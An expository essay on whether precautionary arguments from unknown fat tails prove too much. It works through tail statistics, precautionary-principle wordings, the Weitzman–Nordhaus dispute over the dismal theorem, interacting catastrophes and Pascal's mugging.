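# Whether fat-tail arguments prove too much by applying to every novel technology

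## The argument from unknown tails and the charge that it proves too much

Advocates of precaution sometimes argue for restricting a new technology because nobody knows how bad its worst effects would be or how likely they are. They conclude that nobody is entitled to treat those effects as negligible, and that policy should guard against them first. They have argued this way about climate change, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Critics reply that the first users of every invention understood it poorly, so the same reasoning would have stopped every invention. The term "tail" comes from statistics, where it means the extreme end of a probability distribution, but much of the dispute's history is in environmental law.

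### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution for losses gives the chance of each size of loss, and its tail covers the largest ones. In a thin tail, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls at least exponentially fast as the loss grows. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. In a fat tail, or heavy tail, the chance falls more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is a power law:

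P(loss greater than x) is proportional to x^(−a)

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail.

Comparing an exponential distribution with a power law whose tail index is 1.5 shows the difference. The typical loss here is the median, the size that half of all losses exceed.

| Chance that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Power law, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the typical loss | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 63 |
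| 1,000 times the typical loss | about 1 in 10^301 | about 1 in 63,000 |

An insurer whose losses follow an exponential distribution will never see a loss a thousand times the typical size, but an insurer with a large enough book of power-law risks should expect one. Everyday quantities differ in the same way. Nair, Wierman and Zwart note in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that a person is far more likely to meet someone with ten times the average income than someone ten times the average height.

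Fat tails also make past losses a poor guide to future ones. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, calculate the chance that the largest value in a sample is at least twice the second largest. It is 0.2 percent for 100 draws from a normal distribution, but 50 percent for any number of draws from a power law with tail index 1. Hurricane Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, was the costliest hurricane in United States history until 2005, when Katrina cost $91 billion. When the tail index is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite too, so the average of past losses drifts upward as data come in and never converges.

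Usage varies. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reserve "fat" for tails that eventually follow a power law and "heavy" for tails between thin and fat, such as the log-normal. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) uses "tail index" for 1/a, so a larger index there means a fatter tail.

A single phenomenon can have both thin-tailed and fat-tailed variables. Conte and Kelly point out that hurricane intensity looks thin-tailed, because the lowest central pressure on record, in Hurricane Patricia, was only 1.1 percent below the previous record. Hurricane damage is still fat-tailed. Anyone who calls a technology "fat-tailed" should therefore say which quantity they mean.

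### Tails known to be fat and tails merely unknown

The evidence that hurricane damage has a fat tail comes from data. Conte and Kelly fitted a normal distribution to American storm losses, which gave a 1 percent chance that a storm would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 storms had done so. Using a more flexible model that allowed for either a thin or a fat tail, they rejected a thin tail.

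Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is harder to estimate from data because some of the feedbacks play out over centuries, longer than the modern temperature record. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions decline like a power law or exponentially. The economist Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, sees good reasons to think the distributions of future temperatures and impacts are fat-tailed, but concedes that "we don't even know the probability distributions", so the tail here describes a state of belief. Martin Weitzman, whose dismal theorem holds that expected loss can be unbounded under such uncertainty, showed that part of the tail's fatness comes from ignorance itself. A forecaster who does not know the spread of a bell curve has to average over many possible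 spreads, including wide ones, and the average can have a much fatter tail than any single bell curve.

This second kind of tail comes from a lack of data, so more data can thin it. It also arises very easily, because anyone who knows little about a new technology, whatever it is, will be very uncertain about how bad its worst effects could be. The argument for precaution therefore applies very broadly, which is why critics can charge that it proves too much.

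### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the unknown-tail argument runs as follows.

1. The technology is new.
2. The frequency of past harms does not reveal the worst outcomes that the technology could produce.
3. Those outcomes may be irreversible.
4. Where the worst outcomes of an activity are unknown and may be irreversible, precaution should govern decisions about it.
5. So precaution should govern decisions about the technology.

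The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, defends a strong form of step 4. He thinks uncertainty strengthens the case for action, though most people think it weakens it. His reason is that where nobody can calculate a risk, nobody knows how bad the harm will get. On his view, a sceptic who distrusts climate models has more reason to cut emissions than someone who trusts them, since an unreliable model can err in either direction and underestimating the harm is worse than overestimating it. Read compares the climate to a volcano that a pollutant makes less stable. It would be irresponsible to keep discharging the pollutant merely because nobody could say how likely or how large an eruption would be.

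The volcano example is persuasive, but it assumes a good deal of knowledge. People know that volcanoes erupt, and in the story they know that the pollutant destabilises this one. They don't know the probability or magnitude of an eruption. Premises 1 to 3 can be true of a technology even when nobody knows that much about it.

### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much when its form would also establish something plainly false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who insists that nobody can be an atheist, because it is impossible to disprove God's existence. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can disbelieve in Bigfoot.

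The same five steps apply to a new brand of glue. Because the glue is new, the record of older glues does not show the worst it could do. For all anyone has shown, the worst is irreversible. By this argument, precaution should govern the glue, along with every new alloy, food colouring and card game. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen making a related complaint about AI. He writes that catastrophe from AI is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and that nobody should be impressed that it is on a par with the others.

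If the conclusion about glue is absurd, something in the argument is wrong, but the absurdity does not show what. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, distinguishes three things a critic might mean by the charge: that a premise is false, that the form of the argument is invalid, or that the premises support the conclusion but not conclusively. Mizrahi's example is Anselm's proof that God exists because the greatest conceivable being must exist. The monk Gaunilo answered that a perfect island would have to exist on the same grounds. If the parallel holds, it refutes Anselm's proof, but a reader still has to work out whether the fault lies in a premise or in the logic.

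All three diagnoses could apply to the unknown-tail argument. A critic looking for a false premise will probably reject step 4 and deny that ignorance alone can justify precaution. Step 2 is also open to doubt, because thousands of glues have done no lasting harm, and that is some evidence about the next one, even if it is new. A critic of the logic can object that the argument is invalid because "may" changes meaning between steps. In step 3 it need only mean that nobody has ruled the outcome out, but step 4 is plausible only if it means that there is a real chance of it. On the mildest diagnosis, which preserves the most of the argument, the premises supply a reason for precaution that particular knowledge can outweigh. What chemists know about glue would quickly outweigh it, but the reason for precaution would last longer for a technology about which there is less to know.

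A defender can also accept the supposedly absurd conclusion, as Read partly does. Read wants long, closed testing of technologies that could spread like an epidemic and slow, small-scale introduction of others that might do harm at scale. Read acknowledges that this would seriously slow technological progress, so pointing out that the argument would hold back innovation does not rebut Read's position.

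Read does not extend the argument to what Read calls mad threats, such as a giant pumpkin taking revenge on the Earth. Read holds that no algorithm separates these from credible threats. Telling them apart is a matter of judgement, too basic to need a criterion, and Read cites Wittgenstein's remark that a doubt requires grounds. This rules out the pumpkin, but it helps less where sensible people disagree about whether a threat is credible, and those are the cases in which anyone would want a criterion. It also concedes that the argument does not rest on ignorance alone, since a threat needs grounds before it counts.

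### The precautionary principle

The policy version of the argument is the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up as "better safe than sorry". Neil Manson found three parts in all of its many wordings, in an analysis that *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) takes up. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the link between the activity and that harm, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold.

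Two wordings of the precautionary principle dominate the literature. Governments adopted the first, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The second came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

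The Rio wording does little more than rule out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. Turner and Hartzell note that someone who took no precautions would still comply, so long as they never cited uncertainty as the reason. The Wingspread wording requires action at a very low threshold, and Turner and Hartzell wonder whether it would apply to someone using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the resulting complaint the dilemma objection. It holds that the weak version of the principle is trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version is incoherent, since regulations carry their own risks and the principle therefore forbids the steps it recommends.

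The unknown-tail argument sits at the strong end. It closely resembles what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, in which the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is bare possibility: nobody has excluded it. Manson's objection copies a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. Perhaps another god punishes those who believe for the sake of reward. In the same way, for all anyone knows, the precaution will itself bring on the catastrophe. A ban on a new pesticide might end in famine. This is worse for the argument than the glue. Someone could, at great cost, refuse every new product, but nobody can both impose a ban and refrain from imposing it. (Pascal's mugging, a later thought experiment, exploits the same weakness with a stranger who promises ever larger stakes.)

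The natural repair is to raise the knowledge condition so that only threats with some evidence behind them count. Turner and Hartzell call the difficulty of setting this bar the threshold problem. Everything triggers the principle if the bar is too low, but if it is too high, the principle doesn't apply under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant for. Steel adds that a fixed bar does not remove the incoherence, because the harms of the precaution may also meet it. Steel instead proposes proportionality, which requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends and favors the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

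Stephen Gardiner proposed a different restriction, based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. For example, it favors a gamble that pays 7 or 6 over one that pays 15 or 5. Gardiner would apply it only where probabilities are unavailable or very insecure, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. Steel objects that the choice in such cases is so easy that many rival rules would recommend the same option. Requiring the outcomes to be realistic also reintroduces the threshold.

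Writers on AI have left the same gap. An article in Lawfare reports a widely held view that precautionary regulation, and maximin in particular, may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes a sliding scale: the greater the potential damage, the lower the threshold for taking a risk seriously. Both require a risk to meet some threshold, which is enough to exempt the glue, but neither specifies how high that threshold should be.

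### Three tests, and two ways for a test to fail

Three tests could separate the technologies to which the unknown-tail argument applies from those to which it does not. The mechanism test requires that someone can state a causal path from the technology to catastrophe, and that the path survives checking. The heavy-tail test requires evidence or theory showing that the variable which determines the harm is heavy-tailed. The spread test, which is close to Nassim Taleb's version of the precautionary principle, requires that the harm can copy, propagate or amplify itself without further human action. In Manson's terms, the mechanism and heavy-tail tests tighten the knowledge condition, and the spread test tightens the damage condition.

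A test for when the argument applies can raise a false alarm by applying it to something harmless (a type I error) or miss a real danger (a type II error). It is trivial to avoid either error alone, since a test that applies the argument to no technology raises no false alarms and one that applies it to every technology misses nothing. Which error is worse depends on the setting. Scientists ordinarily guard most against false positives, which would corrupt the stock of knowledge. Several writers surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that regulators should instead guard more against missed dangers, since it can be disastrous to believe wrongly that a substance is safe. The encyclopedia gives the example of asbestos, which scientists linked to lung disease when it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

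Historical cases can show both kinds of failure, but we can't tell from a case's outcome which kind it was. A technology with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe will usually cause none, and the people who warned against it will look foolish even though they were not wrong. It is fairer to compare the decision a test would have led to, given the evidence at the time, with what later research established about the danger.

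## Climate change and the dismal theorem

The dismal theorem states the unknown-tail argument mathematically. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that the cost of uncertainty about a catastrophe can grow without limit when nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread or how bad the worst would be. William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem would also justify ruinous spending against asteroids. The theorem's assumptions are explicit, so a critic who thinks it proves too much can look for the faulty one.

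### From an unknown spread to an unbounded loss

The model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries away. Consumption today is set at 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all the damage from climate change. If ln C, the logarithm of C, follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, consumption could still collapse, but the probability of a collapse falls so fast with its size that the expected loss stays finite.

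In practice a forecaster has to estimate the spread from n observations, and averaging over the possible spreads fattens the tail. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) gives the textbook result that the average is a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Near its centre this looks much like a bell curve, but its tails follow a power law with tail index n − 1. More data raise the index, but no finite amount makes the tail thin. The original article extends the result to nearly any distribution whose scale is unknown.

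The theorem also relies on a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. Weitzman uses a form common in economics, C^(1−α)/(1−α), where C is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. At α = 2, the value in his numerical examples, utility is −1/C. Each halving of consumption then lowers utility by twice as much as the previous halving, and utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero.

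To combine the two, write C as e^(−y), so that a larger y means a worse collapse. At α = 2 the loss is then e^y, and far out in the tail the probability density of y is proportional to y^(−n). The expected loss is the sum, over all values of y, of

e^y × y^(−n)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so at some point the product stops shrinking and starts to grow, and the sum is infinite. More observations move this turning point to a larger y but never remove it. With 10 observations it is at about y = 10, where consumption is 1/22,000 of today's level. With 30 it is at about y = 30, where consumption is less than a ten-trillionth of today's.

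People would starve long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, which counts as death for the society. He ties this minimum to λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own death. For individuals, studies of the value of a statistical life suggest that λ is roughly 100 times annual consumption. For a civilisation it is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

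The floor makes the expected loss finite. According to the dismal theorem, as λ rises and the floor drops towards zero, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption rises without limit for any given amount of data. Weitzman uses this expected value to measure the cost of uncertainty.

His numerical example sets λ at 1,000 and the probability p that a catastrophe ends life at 0.005. Society should then be willing to pay 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. At α = 2 this share is pλ/(1 + pλ), so it depends heavily on λ, which nobody can observe. The share is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000.

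### Strong and weak tail dominance

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) classifies problems by how much their tails matter. Engineers writing a building code for an earthquake zone might first plan for a once-in-a-century earthquake and forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the exercise for the 1,000-year earthquake, the 10,000-year earthquake and so on. If the rule hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If the rule changes substantially but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls it weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so there is no best rule. The dismal theorem is a case of strong tail dominance.

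Nordhaus also offers a simplified version of the theorem without learning from data. He assumes that when consumption c is close to zero, its probability density is proportional to c^k. A smaller k means a fatter tail, and the tail index of 1/c is k + 1. The loss is proportional to c^(1−α), as before. Multiplying loss by density gives a function proportional to c^(k+1−α), and its integral down to zero consumption is finite only if α is less than k + 2.

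The table shows the expected loss for one pair of values on each side of that line, summed from today's consumption down to a cutoff, in arbitrary units.

| Lowest consumption counted | α = 2, k = 2 | α = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of today's | 0.500 | 18 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.500 | 198 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.500 | 1,998 |

With the first pair, ignoring outcomes where consumption falls below a hundredth of today's level barely changes the answer. With the second, which is one of Nordhaus's examples, each step further into the tail multiplies the answer by about ten. Both pairs have fat tails, but the answer diverges only if the tail is fat enough, given society's aversion to risk.

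In Weitzman's version, the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. A power law in ln C falls more slowly than any power law in C, so the expected loss diverges for every α above 1. Nordhaus considers the use of the logarithm a strong additional assumption. Evidence that losses follow a power law would not be enough to establish it.

### How fat the climate tail is

Weitzman based his warming figures on 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) cited in its 2007 assessment. The panel put the likely range at 2 to 4.5 °C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of the studies and got a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and other natural stores, which raised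 the two thresholds to 11.5 and 22.6 °C. For his example he rounded these to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, and described the estimates as "unbelievably crude".

Nordhaus objects to averaging the studies' upper limits. If one study rests on ten observations and another on ten thousand, this gives both the same weight and makes the combined estimate look far less certain than it is. He argues that the whole distributions should be combined before calculating an upper limit. Weitzman answers that the 22 studies use different models and are not repeated samples from a single one. He adds that even if the correction cut the chance of exceeding 6.4 °C from 5 percent to 2 percent, he would still find the number disturbing.

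Estimates of the middle of a distribution reveal little about its tail. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a power law and a normal distribution to the same two points: a 50 percent chance that climate sensitivity is at least 3 °C and a 15 percent chance that it is at least 4.5 °C.

| Chance that climate sensitivity is at least | Power law | Normal |
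|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12 °C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10 °C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, although they agree about everything that an ordinary study would measure well.

Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* reports that the next IPCC assessment lowered the bottom of the likely range, making it 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and judged anything above 6 °C very unlikely. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C and the very likely range to 2 to 5 °C, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of anything above 5 °C. Weitzman had given a 5 percent chance to anything above 7 °C, so a decade or so of research thinned this part of the tail. This does not directly refute his larger figures, because they include slow releases of carbon that the IPCC's measure leaves out.

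The theorem concerns welfare losses, and a fat tail for temperature produces a fat tail for those losses only if extreme warming does great damage. In Nordhaus's model, 10 °C of warming reduces world output by 19 percent. After two centuries of 2 percent growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman concedes that with damages this mild, extreme warming would hardly matter, however likely it was. He does not believe the damage figure, though he says Nordhaus never meant it for such temperatures. He cites a physiological study which found that, with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would be in places where six hours of exposure to the heat could kill at least once a year.

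### The list of catastrophes

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus objected that climate change is only one of many possible sources of catastrophe. His list, which Bet On It reproduces from a book by Ronald Bailey, includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, strangelets (hypothetical matter that might swallow the Earth), runaway computer systems, rogue weeds, alien invaders, asteroids and "enslavement by advanced robots". Nobody can show that the probability of catastrophe from any of these is exactly zero. Nordhaus wrote, in a line that Weitzman quotes back at him, that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

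Suppose $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid. Nordhaus argues that if utility falls to minus infinity at zero consumption, society should spend the money whether the chance of impact is 10^−10, 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. The size of the probability doesn't matter because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

Nordhaus thinks nobody lives this way. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* summarises his evidence: physicists kept running colliders after reporting a tiny risk to the Earth, and the United States was spending only $4 million a year on tracking asteroids, although one as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year. Behaviour is weak evidence, because a society can neglect a risk by mistake. The 10^−1,000,000 case is stronger evidence, because spending most of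 the world's income on it would be absurd however people behave.

Weitzman had seen the difficulty himself. In his article, he calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asks whether taking it literally would "freeze all progress", but says he does not know the full answer. He also lists other possible sources of catastrophe, in a shorter but similar list to Nordhaus's: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation.

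His first reply is that Nordhaus argues by guilt by association. If the theorem also applies to seven other dangers, then perhaps each of them deserves its own analysis, and climate change still does too. This logic is correct. If a symptom indicates cancer in eight patients, the number of patients is no reason for a doctor to send them all home.

The separate charge of proving too much is that the theorem's demands cannot all be met together, which counts against the theorem in every application, including climate. In the 83 percent example, a society that paid that share of its remaining consumption to insure against each of the first four items on the list would keep 1/1,296 of its original consumption, less than the 1/1,001 floor at which the example counts it as dead.

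### Prior knowledge and data

Weitzman's second reply is that the items on the list differ. In his model, how fat the tail is depends on the sum of inductive knowledge (the number of observations, n) and prior knowledge (theory or background experience that rules out extreme values before the data come in). Where the sum is large, the tail thins quickly and the theorem matters little in practice. He works through two cases.

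Astronomers have good inductive knowledge about asteroids, because they know something about the orbits and about how often large bodies have struck the Earth. An impact that occurs once in a hundred million years has a chance of about 1 in 500,000 over two centuries. A 1 percent chance of 20 °C of warming is thousands of times larger.

Weitzman draws on prior knowledge to judge the risk from genetically modified crops. Wild plants have evolved to survive on their own through millions of years of natural selection acting on an enormous number of mutations, so he thinks it implausible that a plant bred for traits that suit farmers would outcompete them. Invasive "superweeds" have so far been a minor problem in cultivation, and breeders can also insert genes that stop a crop from reproducing. He finds no comparable knowledge for climate, because the geological record shows no injection of greenhouse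 gases as large and rapid as the current one.

The criterion gives a sensible result for the glue. A new glue has no track record of its own, but chemists know a lot about what adhesives can do, and they know that a bad one would harm its users, not the planet. Weitzman makes the scale of possible harm a condition of the theorem. Where a risk affects only a small part of what a society owns, exposure is naturally limited and a fat tail is not a paramount concern. Most inventions pose only this kind of limited risk, so applying the theorem would not stop all progress, even if it stopped some.

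This measure works less well on the disputed cases. Weitzman admits that his comparison may be "little more than raw intuition", and Nassim Taleb and his co-authors reached the opposite verdict on genetically modified crops. Both sides know about natural selection, but they disagree about how much it rules out. A technology that is new in kind has little data and little theory behind it, so the sum of the two is small by definition. By this measure, nanotechnology should worry Weitzman more than climate change does, because climate scientists have ice cores and a century of physics to draw on.

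He does not draw that conclusion. No other catastrophe, he writes, has a "smoking gun" like the 5 and 1 percent figures he derived from published studies. In the 2011 article he stresses that runaway warming through the release of methane has a physical basis and is not merely the product of a mathematical theory. He therefore sets climate apart by the evidence of danger, which is closer to the mechanism test than to the theorem, in which less knowledge always makes matters worse.

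Weitzman's exemption for asteroids also has a formal problem. The theorem holds for any finite amount of data and any prior of the kind he considers, so as λ goes to infinity it applies to asteroids as much as to climate change. Knowledge makes a difference only when λ is fixed and finite. Weitzman acknowledges this when he says that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works if knowledge is large relative to λ. To exempt asteroids, he needs a limit on how bad the end of civilisation would be, which is also what Nordhaus asks for.

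### Whether bounds solve the problem

Nordhaus sets the limit by treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. With λ at 1,000 and a probability of 10^−10, the formula for the 83 percent example gives a willingness to pay of one ten-millionth of consumption. λ would have to exceed a billion for willingness to pay to reach a tenth of consumption. With a bound, therefore, an asteroid with a probability of 10^−1,000,000 justifies almost no spending, and neither do alien invaders if their probability is comparably small.

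Weitzman replies that a bound easily removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the bound. He is right for intermediate probabilities. At a probability of 1 in 200, as the 83 percent example showed, defensible values of λ give answers from a third of consumption to nearly all of it. In Nordhaus's terms, the bound turns strong tail dominance into weak tail dominance, which means that an answer exists but is still very sensitive to the tail.

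Another way to remove the infinity is to bound the uncertain parameter, climate sensitivity. Nordhaus does this with a 400,000-year record of carbon dioxide and temperature from Antarctic ice at Vostok. Because warming raises carbon dioxide as well as the reverse, a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates sensitivity, so its estimate of about 11 °C can serve as a ceiling. He suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C. That rules out strong tail dominance mathematically but is less reassuring in practice, since 12 °C of warming is about where the physiological study found lethal heat over most of the inhabited world. Weitzman answers that even with a ceiling on temperature, nobody knows the ceiling on damage.

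Nordhaus also tried to measure the tail of economic losses directly. He collected output per head for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and looked at how far it fell over ten-year periods. Falls were common. Eleven percent of country-years belonged to periods in which output dropped by at least 15 percent, and in 1.1 percent it dropped by more than half. The estimated tail index was 4.2 for the whole set of disasters and about 2.4 for drops of more than 70 percent. A second data set, on consumption in 24 relatively developed countries over the last century, gave about 3.9 for its 50 largest disasters. With a tail index of a, expected utility is finite as long as α is below a + 1, so at α = 2 all three estimates are safe. For expected marginal utility, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, α has to be below a itself, and 2.4 leaves little room. (Nordhaus states the more generous threshold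 for marginal utility too, because he uses the tail index where his formula calls for k.)

Disasters in single countries are weak evidence about a global collapse, however. The worst observations in the larger set come from the collapse of Liberia's economy, when other countries could still send food and take in refugees. A global collapse would leave no unaffected countries to help. Nordhaus doubts that warming could do more economic harm than world war or genocide, which is plausible for moderate warming but much less so for 10 °C.

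*Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* disputes the theorem's derivation, arguing that the divergence depends on a logarithmic approximation to consumption growth and on an extreme ban on transferring wealth between generations. With an exact measure of growth, the price of insurance against climate damage is unbounded only in a trivial case. If so, the infinity results from the modelling rather than from the nature of catastrophes. Weitzman's usual defence still applies, since he says he cares more about sensitivity to the tail than about the infinity.

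Weitzman's comparison of his model with a rival has a subtler weakness. He supposes that a policymaker gives a 50 percent chance to his fat-tailed model and 50 percent to a critic's thin-tailed one. Policy should then lean towards the fat tail, he argues, as a householder with two equally credible advisers should lean towards buying fire insurance. That sounds reasonable at even odds, but a mixture of a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution has a fat tail whatever the proportions. Without a bound on the loss, a one-in-a-million chance that the fat-tailed model is correct would support the same conclusion as a 50 percent chance, and nobody can rule out a chance that small for almost any alarming model of almost any technology.

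### Infinite losses and finite decisions

The theorem is about an expected value, but choosing a policy requires comparing options, and Nordhaus observes that the original analysis contains no policies. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they might add an infinite amount to the expected loss without affecting how much to spend, because that amount would be the same under every policy. So there can be a well-defined best policy even when the expected loss is infinite.

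Cutting emissions changes the tail of climate risk, whereas nothing can change the risk from an unstoppable asteroid. In the power-law case, Weitzman calculates a 0.8 percent chance of eventually reaching 10 °C if greenhouse gases stabilise at 500 parts per million and a 3.2 percent chance at 700. That is a good reason to prefer 500, but not if the loss is infinite. Some chance of 10 °C or worse remains at both levels, so the expected loss would be infinite at both and the theorem could not rank them. The same problem arises with remedies that have fat tails of their own. Weitzman himself asks how the climate's fat tail compares with those of nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet). Taken literally, strong tail dominance would not recommend any policy, including precaution.

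Nordhaus adds that people can learn and change course. In simulations that Bet On It describes, his model produced a catastrophe only when he combined a climate sensitivity of 10 °C with sudden damage at 3 °C of warming and no policy response. Even with every setting at its extreme, people had eighty years to stop emissions. Weitzman doubts that anyone would read the signals in time. He notes that about 35 percent of each unit of carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years, and 20 percent after 1,000. This disagreement is about facts, and the answer would differ between technologies, because waiting to see is more reasonable when a maker can recall its product than when the product stays in the air for a thousand years.

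### Several catastrophes at once

Both men treated each catastrophe as a separate problem. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this is a mistake even when all the numbers are finite and known. Cost-benefit analysis usually judges each project by itself. This works for a dam, which has no noticeable effect on society's total wealth. Averting a global catastrophe does affect that wealth, and so changes the value of averting another.

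In their simplest example, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Risk aversion is α = 2 and there is no discounting. If only one catastrophe existed, society would pay up to 33 percent of its consumption, now and at the future date, to avert it. When both exist, society would pay up to 40 percent to avert just one, because a further loss hurts people more if they are already going to be poor. But it would pay only 60 percent to avert both, less than twice the 40 percent it would pay for one, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful.

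Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35 percent. Averting either is worth 40 percent, so each passes the usual test. On the example's scale, welfare is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both, so the best policy is to avert only one. Ranking catastrophes by seriousness does not work either. In another example, with three catastrophes, averting the first has by far the greatest benefit relative to its cost, but society does best by averting only the second and third.

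Given this, the other catastrophes on Nordhaus's list do not show that concern about any one of them is misplaced, and their existence can even raise the amount worth paying to prevent that one. But the list does mean that nobody can apply the theorem to each catastrophe separately and add up the resulting amounts. Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* lists only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate, few enough for a government to weigh against each other.

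Weighing catastrophes against each other requires information that the unknown-tail argument does not. Martin and Pindyck assume that each type of catastrophe arrives at a known average rate, destroys a fraction of consumption drawn from a known distribution, and can be averted at a known cost. They admit that estimating the likelihood of nuclear terrorism or a "mega-virus", and the cost of reducing it, is "no easy matter". If the expected loss from even two types of catastrophe were infinite, society would be willing to pay everything it had to avert either one, and the method could not rank them.

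## Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Nordhaus's asteroid with a probability of 10^−1,000,000 is a Pascalian case, in which a minute probability dominates the decision only because the harm is enormous. If every fat-tail argument had this form, the objection that they prove too much would succeed, because anyone can attach a minute probability to any disaster. Philosophers have mostly studied such cases using promised gains. In their standard example, a mugger whose robbery fails promises his victim an enormous gain in return for the money.

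### The mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue about a problem that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back a larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

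Until now Pascal has had reason to refuse, because his trust in the mugger falls faster than the offer rises. The mugger then claims magical powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16, that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal values each extra happy day as much as the last, and the contents of his wallet are worth one such day to him. The mugger offers 10^18 days, so the expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16, or 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

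The mugger succeeds because Pascal gave the same probability to promises of every size. Let p(V) be the probability that a promise of V days comes true, so that the promise is worth p(V) × V. If p(V) falls faster than 1/V, bigger promises are worth less, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. If it falls more slowly, some promise is big enough that Pascal would trade anything he owns for it. The mugger can raise his offer from 10^18 to 10^(10^18) days by adding a few symbols, and it is hard to see why those symbols should make the promise less credible by the same enormous factor. The same reasoning applies to threats. With a new technology there need not even be a mugger, since whoever imagines the catastrophe can choose its size.

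To offset the growing stakes, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability that one person controls the fate of N others roughly in proportion to N, since very few people could ever be in that position. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could suppress such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to act on. For example, an astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for the Earth may control the fate of eight billion people, but she should not need eight billion times the usual evidence.

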